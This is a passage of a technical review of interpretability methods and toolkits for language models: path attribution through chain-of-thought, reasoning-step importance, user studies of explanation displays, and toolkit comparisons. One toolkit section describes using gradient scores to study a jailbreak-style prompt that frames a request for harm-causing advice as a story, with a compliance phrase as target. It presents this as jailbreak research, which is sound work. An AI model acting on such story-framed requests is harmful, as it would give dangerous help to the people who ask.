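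Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the smallest model's IFEval failures. The larger models corrected most of them, and the average score of the instructions fell from zero or above to clearly negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine improvement, but part of the drop is arithmetic. AttnLRP's scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so when a model starts to prefer the right token, scores have to fall somewhere. Only the location of the drop is informative, and scores fell in the task description and the answer so far as well as in the instructions.

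### Why long reasoning breaks a one-step map

Tan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode on every benchmark except GAIA2. With reasoning on, a model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and all of them become part of its input. A heat map that traces the answer back only one step then attributes most of it to the model's own text.

Suppose a prompt contains "Can't eat eggs" (p) and "Quiche Lorraine" (q). The model writes a thought (t), "This customer should avoid the dish", and then answers "unsuitable". The table shows how much each piece of generated text draws directly on earlier text.

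| Generated text | p | q | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought t | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A one-step map of the answer shades the thought darkly, "Can't eat eggs" faintly and "Quiche Lorraine" not at all. If the tool hides the reasoning and rescales the colours, "Can't eat eggs" gets all the credit. The name of the dish still gets none, although the thought depended on it. To include this indirect influence, a tool has to multiply the values along each path and add up the paths:

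p: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

q: 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a task in which Qwen3-8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text. AttnLRP gave about 80% of the total score to the model's reasoning, and more than 90% as the reasoning grew longer. Pan and colleagues then ranked only the input tokens and checked what share of the key ones were in the top 10%. That share fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. A random ranking would put about 10% of them there, so by this measure the map was no better than chance at finding the source.

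*Tokengeist* (2026) describes a tool for long agent conversations that traces each of an agent's messages back to earlier messages, then traces those in turn. On TauBench, a set of agent conversations, this raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87% on average, whether the scores came from average attention or from AT2, the method that learns how much to trust each attention head. Tracing also raised the share from 40% to 77% for a baseline that only compares the meaning of messages and never looks inside the model. Much of the gain therefore comes from following the structure of the conversation, so a tool can find the right source without measuring what the model used.

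### CAGE: adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, automate the sum above in a framework called CAGE. It takes an existing attribution method, applies it to every sentence the model wrote, and stores the scores in a table A with one row per sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that the row adds up to 1. The total influence is

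Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influences, A² the paths through one intermediate sentence, A³ the paths through two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can draw only on earlier text. In the quiche example, A² adds 0.72 for p and 0.18 for q to the answer's direct influences of 0.1 and 0.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up direct influences and ignores the paths between generated sentences. They removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The main comparison used two datasets, MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and Facts, where the output repeats a few claims from a list. With two models, five attribution methods and two measures, this made 40 tests. CAGE did better in all 40, by 11% on average.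 It also did better in 40 out of 40 tests on maths word problems, by 16% on average.

The results overlap heavily because the two measures are similar and every method was tested on the same examples from each dataset. The gains also varied widely. For Qwen3-8B on MorehopQA, when scores came from deleting sentences, CAGE lowered one measure from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). For the same model on Facts, when scores came from context length probing, CAGE lowered it from 0.185 to 0.184.

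In another test, Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons and improved it by 40% on average, but its best average coverage was 0.64. CAGE adds up paths, which can't repair bad scores for the individual steps. With integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B, coverage was 0.16 without CAGE and 0.15 with it.

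CAGE's two rules for the table each have a drawback. Setting negative scores to zero removes all evidence against the output. In the comma example, an instruction that correctly discouraged the comma would get a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant word. Making each row add up to 1 attributes all of a sentence's content to earlier text. Even if the model learned in training that quiche contains eggs, CAGE would attribute that fact to the prompt.

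Walker and Ewetz introduced these rules because the sums can otherwise grow very large or flip between positive and negative. They report that relaxing either rule consistently made the results worse. This was clear for scores from deleting sentences, but scores that combine attention with integrated gradients did as well or slightly better when rows did not have to sum to 1.

### FlashTrace: faster, with fewer steps back

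CAGE works with sentences partly to save computation, since a token-level table would need a separate attribution for every generated token. Pan and colleagues say that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain an output of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, scores all the tokens in a span together.

The shortcut relies on the fact that a token's projected value vector vⱼ is the same whichever position attends to it. If the positions i in a span give token j attention weights αᵢⱼ, its total contribution in one head is

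Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The tool can add up the attention weights first and handle each vector only once, however long the span is. FlashTrace then measures how much the span's combined vector Y would shrink without the contribution Z:

score = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

Here ‖Y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in Y. If Y = (3, 1) and Z = (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) works against Y and scores zero, so FlashTrace also discards opposing evidence.

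Adding vectors before scoring them can hide influence too. Suppose two target tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and an earlier token contributes (1, 0) to each. Scoring the targets separately gives the earlier token 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the vectors are added first, the earlier token scores 0 because the two targets cancel out.

FlashTrace first scores how much earlier tokens contributed to the answer. It then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights and traces those tokens back in the same way to reach the prompt. Each of these hops takes about as much compute as one run of the model. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace was more than 130 times as fast as existing methods and more faithful in deletion tests, and that even one extra hop helped. They caution that the scores measure how much information passes from one token to another, not causal effects.

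Tracing only a few hops may miss influence that arrives by many weak paths. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example from a model that reads images, where the important detail was an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of the image's 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest single path, and second by the sum of all paths. Their formula for the sum matches CAGE's except in how it scales the table and weights longer paths. FlashTrace follows more than one path, however, so this comparison with a single path doesn't show that FlashTrace would miss the cap.

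*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports better results than FlashTrace with a method that keeps negative scores. On tests that hide a fact in a long text, the method found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens, and it also did better on most deletion tests. This suggests that a tool can handle long reasoning without discarding opposing evidence.

### AttriCoT: removing one step at a time

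*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses ablation instead. Its method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the remaining text and records the probability of each later output unit. This takes one run per unit and generates no new text. With 10 prompt units and 90 output units, 100 runs give scores for all 4,905 pairs of an earlier unit and a later output unit. The method needs one more run on the original text if its probabilities are not already available.

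AttriCoT then fits a linear model to the results, in which each unit adds a fixed amount to the log probability of each later unit. Wei and colleagues call this a structural causal model. In the default version, the fit returns the drop that each removal caused, because there is one measurement for each unknown. This version is therefore leave-one-out ablation applied to every step, and it has the same weakness with repeated information. A second version also removes random pairs of units. It doubles the computation and improved the scores only slightly, but a random sample will contain few pairs whose units repeat each other.

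Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles, using four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measured how far the log probability of each later unit fell. AttriCoT beat its closest competitor, a masking method called Thought Anchors, in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it led the better version of that method by 3% to 19%. Rankings produced by prompting language models did much worse, even with the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

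The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT ranks units by the quantity the test measures. Thought Anchors instead uses changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens, including ones the model did not write.

Across the outputs, the prompt mattered most for the first few steps, then less, then more again between about the middle and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that models look back at the question to check an answer they have found, but have not yet tested this explanation.

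| | CAGE | FlashTrace | AttriCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the experiments | Sentence | Token | Sentence or step |
| Influence through reasoning | Adds up all paths | Follows a few hops | Scores each link but does not add up paths |
| Evidence against the output | Set to zero | Set to zero | Kept as a negative score |
| Main cost | Attribution for every generated sentence | About one model run per hop | One model run per unit |
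| Access needed | Depends on the attribution method | Model internals | Token probabilities |

AttriCoT's table of scores is close to the one CAGE builds using deletion, so a tool could compute the links once, show them with their signs, and offer the sum of all paths as a second view.

All three methods hold the model's written reasoning fixed. In the quiche example, the total of 0.82 therefore describes only relationships within the existing text. If the developer deleted "Can't eat eggs", the model would probably write a different thought, so the developer would have to run the model again to measure the effect.

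### Which reasoning steps matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested how well the text of a model's reasoning reveals which steps mattered. They used maths problems and five reasoning models, and counted a step as important if the model needed it to reach the correct answer.

To find the important steps, they removed steps one at a time, starting with those ranked least important, and kept each removal only if the model could still answer correctly. A good ranking leaves few steps. Ranking by gradients left between 18% and 31% of the steps, while having Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text and rank them left between 31% and 43%. Removing steps in random order left between 22% and 33%, a better result than Gemini's ranking. However, the random version had an advantage because it could try removing any step and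 made many more attempts.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time. Gemini, given the full text up to the step being judged, was right at most 60% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The probes could judge a step before the model had written any later steps.

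The comparison with Gemini is uneven because only the probes learned from labelled examples. A fairer comparison is with ModernBERT, a text model that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same task. It did better when it could see the earlier steps but still trailed the probes. The clues are in the text, since probes worked just as well on the activations of a different model that had only read the same reasoning. But they seem hard to pick out without a strong model's internal representation of the whole problem.

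A model's reasoning can even sound undecided after its answer is mostly settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. This jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work afterward, but the answer hardly changed.

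Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on difficult maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest of the reasoning, it stayed the same in 61%. With 50% of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later steps therefore still have some effect, since changing half of their numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because cutting off the reasoning left the model no later steps in which to recover from the earlier errors.

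A display that shows only the text of the reasoning, or uses another model to mark the key steps, can thus direct readers to passages that look thoughtful but made little difference. A one-step heat map has a similar fault because it favours text close to the final answer, and that text may come long after the answer stopped changing. A better display would colour each step by a score computed from the model's activations or by removing the step, and mark where the answer stopped changing. Nikankin and colleagues studied only maths problems, where a checker can test whether the answer is still correct. A tool for open-ended writing would need another way to decide whether a step was necessary.

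## Whether the displays help people

People may like a display, work faster with it or make better judgements. User studies have often found one of these effects without the others, so high satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that a tool improves decisions.

Early research on coloured text, such as Schuff and colleagues' 2022 study of word length, tested whether people could read the shading correctly. More recent studies measure what people do with a display, such as whether they accept a wrong answer or notice a change in a model's behaviour.

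### Highlights and wrong answers

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that the model writes itself. Its prompting method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, makes a model repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then answer with matching tags around those facts. Software turns the tags into colours. In the quiche example, "Can't eat eggs" in the prompt and "this customer avoids eggs" in the answer might both appear in yellow. The method doesn't measure whether the answer depended on the tagged words, so the highlights are the model's own account of which facts matter, not attribution scores.

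In the user study, 63 students each judged whether 10 answers to maths problems and reading questions were correct, with a limit of two minutes per answer. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. One group saw highlights on the answers, and the other did not. The table restates the published accuracy figures as the share of answers that students accepted.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
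|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 84% | 79% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 45% | 28% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, especially wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers is also more certain. It is about 2.6 standard errors, assuming the groups were equal in size and the published spreads describe differences between students. Under the same assumptions, the increase for right answers is only 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

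Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, students with highlights would judge about 815 correctly, compared with 782 without them. But they would catch only 55 of the 100 errors instead of 72. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 900 correctly and catch no errors, so total accuracy is a poor measure of how well people check a model's work.

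The extra trust may arise because a wrong answer can quote every fact correctly but combine the facts badly. Matching colours show that the facts came from the question, and a hurried reader may assume that the calculation is right too. Measured attribution scores might instead help readers notice errors if the scores fell on irrelevant words when the model was wrong, but this study can't show whether that would happen.

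The comparison also leaves out tagging's effect on the models' own accuracy, because both groups judged answers that models had written with the tagging method. Tagging improved that accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on average in four of the five groups of tasks tested, so users of the method would have slightly fewer errors to catch.

### Tokens, pairs and phrases

A tool designer also has to decide what to highlight. Sun's thesis compares highlighting single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. In its example, a model uses a passage about the Rodney King riots to check the claim that the riots took place in the most populous county in the USA.

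- **Single tokens** might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". They show which words mattered but not how the claim and the passage fit together.
- **Token pairs** might link "USA" in one text to "California" in the other. They show that the model compared the two texts, but the reader has to guess why those words belong together.
- **Phrase pairs** might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". This is much closer to how a person would explain the match.

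Sun tested the three forms on fact-checking and on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The tests used two older models, BERT and BART, and three attribution techniques, which gave 12 combinations across the two tasks. To keep the comparison fair, each form could mark the same number of distinct tokens.

Phrase pairs overlapped most with the links that human annotators had marked. They also helped most when a second model was trained to predict the first model's answers. But they never came first on comprehensiveness, the test that removes the marked text, where single tokens came first in seven combinations and token pairs in five. Phrases probably score lower on this test because they include words such as "the" and "in", which make them readable but contribute little to the prediction.

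Sun also measured how concentrated the scores were, on the assumption that people find an explanation easier to follow if a few items dominate. The measure is entropy:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is item i's share of the total score. Three items with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have a complexity of 0.39, while three equal items have 1.10. Phrase pairs and single tokens did better than token pairs on this measure. The tests involved no people, so they can't show which form readers would understand best.

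In another part of the thesis, people did judge explanations built from phrase pairs. The system explained in words why a fact-checking model was uncertain, by pointing out where the claim and the evidence agreed or conflicted. One version steered the model's attention towards the selected phrases, and the other only mentioned them in the prompt. The steered version was more faithful, but people rated the prompt-only version as more helpful. The ratings in MExGen also didn't match the results of deletion tests.

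### Finding out what a prompt change did

Users of counterfactual tools also have to read the outputs and work out which differences come from the edit rather than from random sampling. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotlight, a tool that compares hundreds of outputs from two prompts and lists token patterns, or sets of words that appear much more often in one group.

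In one demonstration of Spotlight, a Llama 2 model wrote 500 short stories about a doctor. About 73% of the doctors were women. When the prompt named the doctor "Dr.Smith", 499 of 500 were men, and Spotlight listed the pattern "He, he". An attribution score for "Smith" in a single story could show that the name mattered, but not that it had changed the doctor's gender across the set.

The researchers recruited 50 people online for a user study and analysed the results of 47. Most had never tried to improve a prompt, and 87% had never programmed. Each participant compared two pairs of text groups, one pair with a token pattern and one without. Each group contained 10 texts of about 30 words. The groups differed in a doctor's gender in the first scenario and in a farmer's crops in the second, where one group had corn and the other had maize and beans.

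Without a pattern, fewer than 60% of participants noticed the gender difference and only 25% noticed the crop difference. Patterns significantly raised the success rate in both scenarios, and more so for the crops. However, the test conditions favored the tool. For the farming texts, the display listed "maize, beans" as appearing more often in group 1, which is almost the answer. Every pattern shown was also correct, so the study didn't test how people react to misleading ones.

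Patterns did little to stop people from seeing differences that weren't there. In the farming texts, where the crops were the only systematic difference, 54% of participants without a pattern and 43% of those with one reported another difference, such as farm size or the use of machinery. Hedderich and colleagues suggest telling users when a pattern covers all the significant differences.

The effect on speed is less certain. Average time fell from 208 to 171 seconds for the doctor texts and from 301 to 207 seconds for the farming texts, but participants varied so much that both drops could be chance. Participants found the task significantly easier with patterns, but the improvements in reported effort and confidence were not statistically significant.

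### Graphs of an argument

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a graph helps people judge a model's reasoning better than text does. Their tool, Graphionale, has GPT-5.4 write an argument for an answer, then draws the argument as a map. Each node contains a short statement, and the links show which statements support or oppose others. Users can open and close branches or hover over a node to read its full text. Like the highlights in the first study, these graphs show reasoning that a model wrote, not a measurement of what influenced its answer.

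The study had 204 participants in four groups. Each group worked on either verbal or visual puzzles and saw arguments either as graphs or as text with headings and bullet points. In a typical verbal puzzle, participants used a person's activities at different times of day to work out when that person could have visited a park. In the visual puzzles, they had to find the rule behind a grid of shapes. Participants answered 15 questions. After their first answer to each question, they saw an argument and could change their answer. Five of the arguments supported a wrong answer.

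The table shows the effect of graphs compared with text. The two results marked as not significant are calculated from the published statistics.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument | −14 points | +11 points (not significant) |
| Found the right answer despite a wrong argument | +13 points | −23 points |
| Rejected a right argument | +3 points (not significant) | +19 points |
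| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Rating of mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

The first three rows are in percentage points. For verbal puzzles, graphs improved people's judgement but left them less satisfied. For visual puzzles, people liked the graphs more but judged worse with them. They also answered faster with graphs, taking 28 seconds per question compared with 37 for text, so neither satisfaction nor speed indicated better judgement in this case.

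The benefit for verbal puzzles came entirely from hard questions, where people followed wrong arguments less often with graphs, by 20 percentage points. It was also concentrated among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. Those people tended to reject more right arguments too when they saw graphs, so some of their improvement may have come from being more suspicious of all arguments.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the graphs made flawed reasoning in visual puzzles look more credible. This can be only part of the explanation, because it should have led people to reject fewer correct arguments, and they rejected more. They also suggest that people struggled to connect abstract statements with the shapes in the picture, which fits the results better. Participants asked for colours and labels on the picture itself.

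The planted errors also may not represent real ones well. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to argue for a wrong answer, and many of the resulting arguments contained false evidence or conclusions that did not follow. A graph that lays out each step makes such faults easier to find. A model that reaches a wrong answer without being told to might produce an argument with fewer visible faults.

### Trust in a system that shows its work

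*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) studies LinkQ, which answers questions from a knowledge graph. A language model turns the user's question into a database query, and the user can inspect the query before running it. LinkQ has five displays: a diagram of the current stage of work, the query with an explanation, a table of the query's entities and relations, a graph of its structure, and a graph of the results.

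These displays show steps the system actually took, unlike a rationale that a model writes for the reader. But a query the system ran can still answer a different question from the one the user asked. In a test of 120 questions, LinkQ answered 54% to 92% correctly, depending on the type of question.

Fourteen practitioners used LinkQ for 60 to 90 minutes each while thinking aloud. Three had helped with its early design. The researchers warned everyone that LinkQ made mistakes, and they chose some questions it tended to get wrong. Many participants still trusted wrong answers, and some invented reasons to believe them. When LinkQ wrongly gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the 2023 Oscar for best picture, one participant suggested that the sequel might explain the answer. When it wrongly found no vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had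 none.

People trusted different displays depending on their expertise. Participants who knew knowledge graphs well studied the query's structure and generally believed the answer if the query looked sensible. One was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be correct. Participants with little experience of knowledge graphs almost never looked at the query first.

The diagram of LinkQ's progress was the clear favourite, and Li and colleagues consider it the most likely cause of the excess trust. Everyone preferred the table to the graph of results, which nobody used as their main view. The most useful checks drew on information outside the explanation. Seven participants followed links to the source entries, and five asked further questions to see whether the facts agreed. Four accepted answers without checking them.

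The study describes how people came to trust wrong answers, but it had no comparison group without the displays, so it can't measure how much the displays contributed. The participants might have trusted a plain answer just as much.

### Do several displays help more than one?

Combining displays might let each correct the weaknesses of another. LinkQ offers only weak evidence on this because every participant saw all five displays. Participants often treated a plausible graph and a plausible summary as two reasons to believe the same wrong answer. Both came from the same misreading of the question, so their agreement was little evidence that the answer was right.

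A fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, included in Sun's thesis, comes closer to testing whether the displays help people. Participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and the model's certainty, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. Participants relied mainly on the evidence. Both passages were opened for every claim by 64% of participants, and only three people never opened any.

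The explanations did not make people rely too much on the model, and participants found the two kinds about equally useful. Some used the source passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. This supports pairing an explanation with its sources so readers can check it independently. Because every participant could open the passages, the study can't show how people would have done with explanations alone, and access to the passages may have obscured differences between the two kinds.

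None of these studies compares attribution, attention, counterfactual and knowledge-graph displays on the same task with the same users. Their results can't be combined into a ranking because the studies used different tasks, such as judging whether an answer is right or spotting a change between two prompts.

To compare the displays directly, a study could ask people to predict whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour, as Karvonen and colleagues asked AI observers to do. Different groups would see no display, one of the four displays, or all four together. Another group should see convincing displays with shuffled scores, to separate the value of the information from the effect of seeing any explanation. The study would need to be large, since Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 171 participants to detect a medium-sized effect with only four groups.

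## What existing toolkits combine and what a joint framework needs

A study that compares all four kinds of display would need software that can produce them for the same model and prompt. None of the six toolkits described here produces all four, although several combine two or three.

### LIT, an early attempt

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, which puts several analysis tools in one browser window because switching between separate ones could take a developer days of work. LIT shows heat maps of attribution scores, attention maps and statistics for a whole dataset. Users can also create counterfactuals by editing an example by hand, or have LIT generate them by substituting words, translating a sentence into another language and back, or searching for changes that cause the model to make mistakes.

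One LIT example tests whether a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. The classifier was right about all 56 sentences in the dataset that contained "not". For the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the heat maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". When the researchers deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive, and when they changed "ultimate" to "worst", it became mildly positive. These edits confirmed that both highlighted words mattered. However, LIT leaves such edits to the user, so many heat maps will go untested.

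A second example leaves out that step. A summarisation model wrongly wrote that a "former captain" had replaced the cricketer Alastair Cook as captain. LIT retrieved the 25 most similar training examples, which contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. This suggests that the training data made the phrase more likely, but similarity alone can't prove that those examples caused the error.

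LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once. It relied little on a model's internals, so it worked with almost any model that runs from Python but needed extra code for methods such as integrated gradients. Sequence Salience, the tool used in the quiche example, is a later addition to LIT for long prompts and generated text.

### Libraries for generative models

Captum is a general library for explaining neural networks. According to *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation for its language-model tools, users can score each token of an answer or the answer as a whole. If the user doesn't supply an answer, the model generates one, limited by default to 25 new tokens, which may end before the part that matters. Captum can also repeat a calculation and average the scores, but it runs once by default, and the result doesn't show how much the scores varied.

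Inseq extends Captum's methods to text generation and adds others, including attention weights and contrastive attribution. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a command that finds which words of an answer are sensitive to removing the context, then attributes those words to parts of the context. In one example, a model answered a question using passages from Wikipedia, but none of the passages scored highly for the answer itself. When the researchers asked the question again without the passages, the model still answered correctly, so the low scores were a useful clue that it had learned the answer in training.

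Interpreto includes ten attribution methods and concept explanations, which give readable labels to recurring patterns in a model's activations. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) illustrate their combined use with an imaginary developer whose emotion classifier makes mistakes even though the highlighted words look sensible. The concepts suggest that the classifier confuses "fear" with "sadness". The developer then discovers that two data sources used different numbers for the same labels, a fault that highlighting input words could not have revealed. Interpreto's attribution and concept methods are still separate, but Poché and colleagues plan to make them compatible.

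IBM's ICX360 toolkit (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) covers models that return only text as well as those that provide probabilities or gradients. Its three methods include MExGen, an attribution method, and CELL, a counterfactual method. CELL uses a second language model to replace words in the prompt until the response changes in a chosen way, for instance by contradicting the original.

The third method, Token Highlighter, uses gradients and can explain an answer that the model hasn't given. In one example, the prompt asks for advice on causing physical harm as part of a story about a warrior teaching recruits. The target, meaning the answer to be explained, is "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The request scored 0.190, while the two sentences that set up the story scored 0.152 and 0.136. This target is useful for studying jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards,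 because it shows which parts of a prompt most affect how likely the model is to comply. The score is the length of a gradient, so it doesn't show whether a part makes compliance more or less likely.

ICX360 contains both attribution and counterfactual methods, but as separate explainers. A user who wants CELL to test a phrase that MExGen ranked highly has to connect the two explainers themselves.

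The toolkits' own comparisons warrant caution. Wei and colleagues list ICX360 in a table as the only one of seven toolkits or methods that explains a full answer. But they write in the text that Captum uses the log probability of the entire output, and Captum's documentation describes scores for whole answers.

### ELIA: explanations in words

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make such analyses accessible to non-specialists. ELIA is a web application that studies one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. It has three pages:

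- An attribution page shows heat maps calculated with Inseq.
- A function vector page compares the model's internal state on the user's prompt with its average state on known tasks, such as translation.
- A circuit page shows an attribution graph of how internal features lead to the output.

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives each chart with a summary of the data, writes an explanation, and splits it into separate claims. Software checks the numerical claims against the data, and Qwen judges whether the more general ones are plausible. Between 87% and 100% of claims passed, depending on the type of analysis.

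These figures show that the text mostly matches the charts, which is a much weaker result than showing that it matches the model. According to one explanation, the word "of" helped to connect "capital" with "France", which led the model to "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because "of" had an average attribution score of 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08, but that score can't show that the word connected anything. Eidt and Feldhus ran a better test on the circuit page. Switching off the features and paths that ELIA had identified changed the output probability much more than switching off random ones.

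Eighteen computer science students, mostly with little or moderate experience of language models, tried ELIA for about an hour each. They rated the attribution page significantly lower than the other two, and the heat map received the lowest score for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5. They often found it overwhelming when a display showed a lot of information at once.

The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30), and they conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding. But with 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.7, and the questions may have been easy. The scores also compare groups of users, not pages with and without written explanations, so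 they can't show whether the explanations helped.

### How the toolkits compare

The code for all six toolkits is public. The last column of the table gives the version or date each row describes, and later releases may have added features.

| Toolkit | Families | Access needed | What it explains in generated text | Unit of text | Built-in checks | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Attribution, attention, counterfactual | Any model that runs from Python; internals for some displays | Predictions and token probabilities | Token | User's own edits, dataset statistics | 2020 |
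| Captum | Attribution | Probabilities or gradients | Each token or the whole answer | Tokens or user-defined segments | Faithfulness measures | March 2026 |
| Inseq | Attribution, attention | Model weights | Each token | Token; scores can be merged | None for faithfulness | 0.6.0 (2024) |
| ICX360 | Attribution, counterfactual | Text only, probabilities or gradients | Phrases, sentences or whole answers | Words to paragraphs | Deletion curves | November 2025 |
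| Interpreto | Attribution, concepts | Model weights | Each token | Token, word or sentence | Insertion and deletion tests | 2025 |
| ELIA | Attribution, attribution graphs, function vectors | Supplied model only | Each token | Token | Claims checked against data, circuit ablation | 2026 |

None of the six toolkits includes a knowledge graph of outside facts. A publication date is weak evidence of whether a project is still maintained, so before choosing a library, a developer should check that it has a recent release and runs with the current version of the model software.

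### What a joint framework would need

Showing the four displays in one window would not give them a common scale. An attribution score may be a change in a logit, an attention weight is a share, and a link in a knowledge graph often has no number. A joint framework should therefore first set one target, one unit of text and one baseline. It could then convert what each display highlights into an edit and report how much the edit changed the target. For example, the user would see that replacing one sentence reduced the share of answers that warned against the quiche by 30 percentage points. Fixing these settings would also remove most of the mismatches that Sarpong and Commey's protocol checks for when two methods disagree.

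**Interactions between tokens** call for edits that change several things at once. A simple measure compares the effect of removing two items together with the effects of removing each alone:

interaction = drop(a and b) − drop(a) − drop(b)

In the egg example, removing both warnings lowers the logit by 4 and removing either one lowers it by 0, so the interaction is 4. A positive value means the items can replace each other. If the logit were 4ab instead, removing either item or both would lower it by 4, and the interaction would be 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, which means the items have their effect only together. Five shortlisted items have 10 pairs, but 100 sentences have 4,950, so attribution is still useful for choosing what to test.

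**Very long contexts** make a shortlist essential. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, leave-one-out needs 100,001 model runs, and a single attention head's map contains about 5 billion weights. A tool can score sections first and examine only the highest-scoring ones, but it may discard something important. Replacing the shortlisted text with neutral text in one test, and everything else in another, would catch many of these mistakes.

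| Shortlist replaced | Everything else replaced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The shortlist contains what the answer needed |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The shortlist missed the important text |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The answer needed text from both parts |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | Both parts contain the information, or the model didn't need it |

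The last case is ambiguous because the answer may come from facts stored in the model's weights. The tool can check this by replacing both parts and asking only the question, as Sarti and colleagues did. If the answer stays the same, the model probably relied on its training; otherwise, the prompt probably contained the information twice. Adding a false statement to the prompt can then test whether the answer depends on a particular fact.

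**Measuring influence through reasoning or tool calls** requires testing each edit in two ways. The first keeps the text the model has already written and measures the direct effect. The second has the model regenerate everything after the edit and measures the total effect. Methods such as CAGE can suggest where the indirect influence runs, but they hold the written reasoning fixed. With an agent, an edit may also change a search query and therefore the documents it returns. The tool should save the original search results, because otherwise a change on the web between two runs could look like an effect of the edit.

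**Closed models** provide only text, so a framework that covers them has to sample many answers and report its uncertainty. If a behaviour appears in shares p₁ and p₂ of n answers to the original and edited prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

When both shares are near 50%, 30 answers per prompt give a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 192 answers per prompt. With the usual 5% threshold, testing 20 edits that have no effect will produce one false alarm on average, so a tool should retest any surprising result with new samples.

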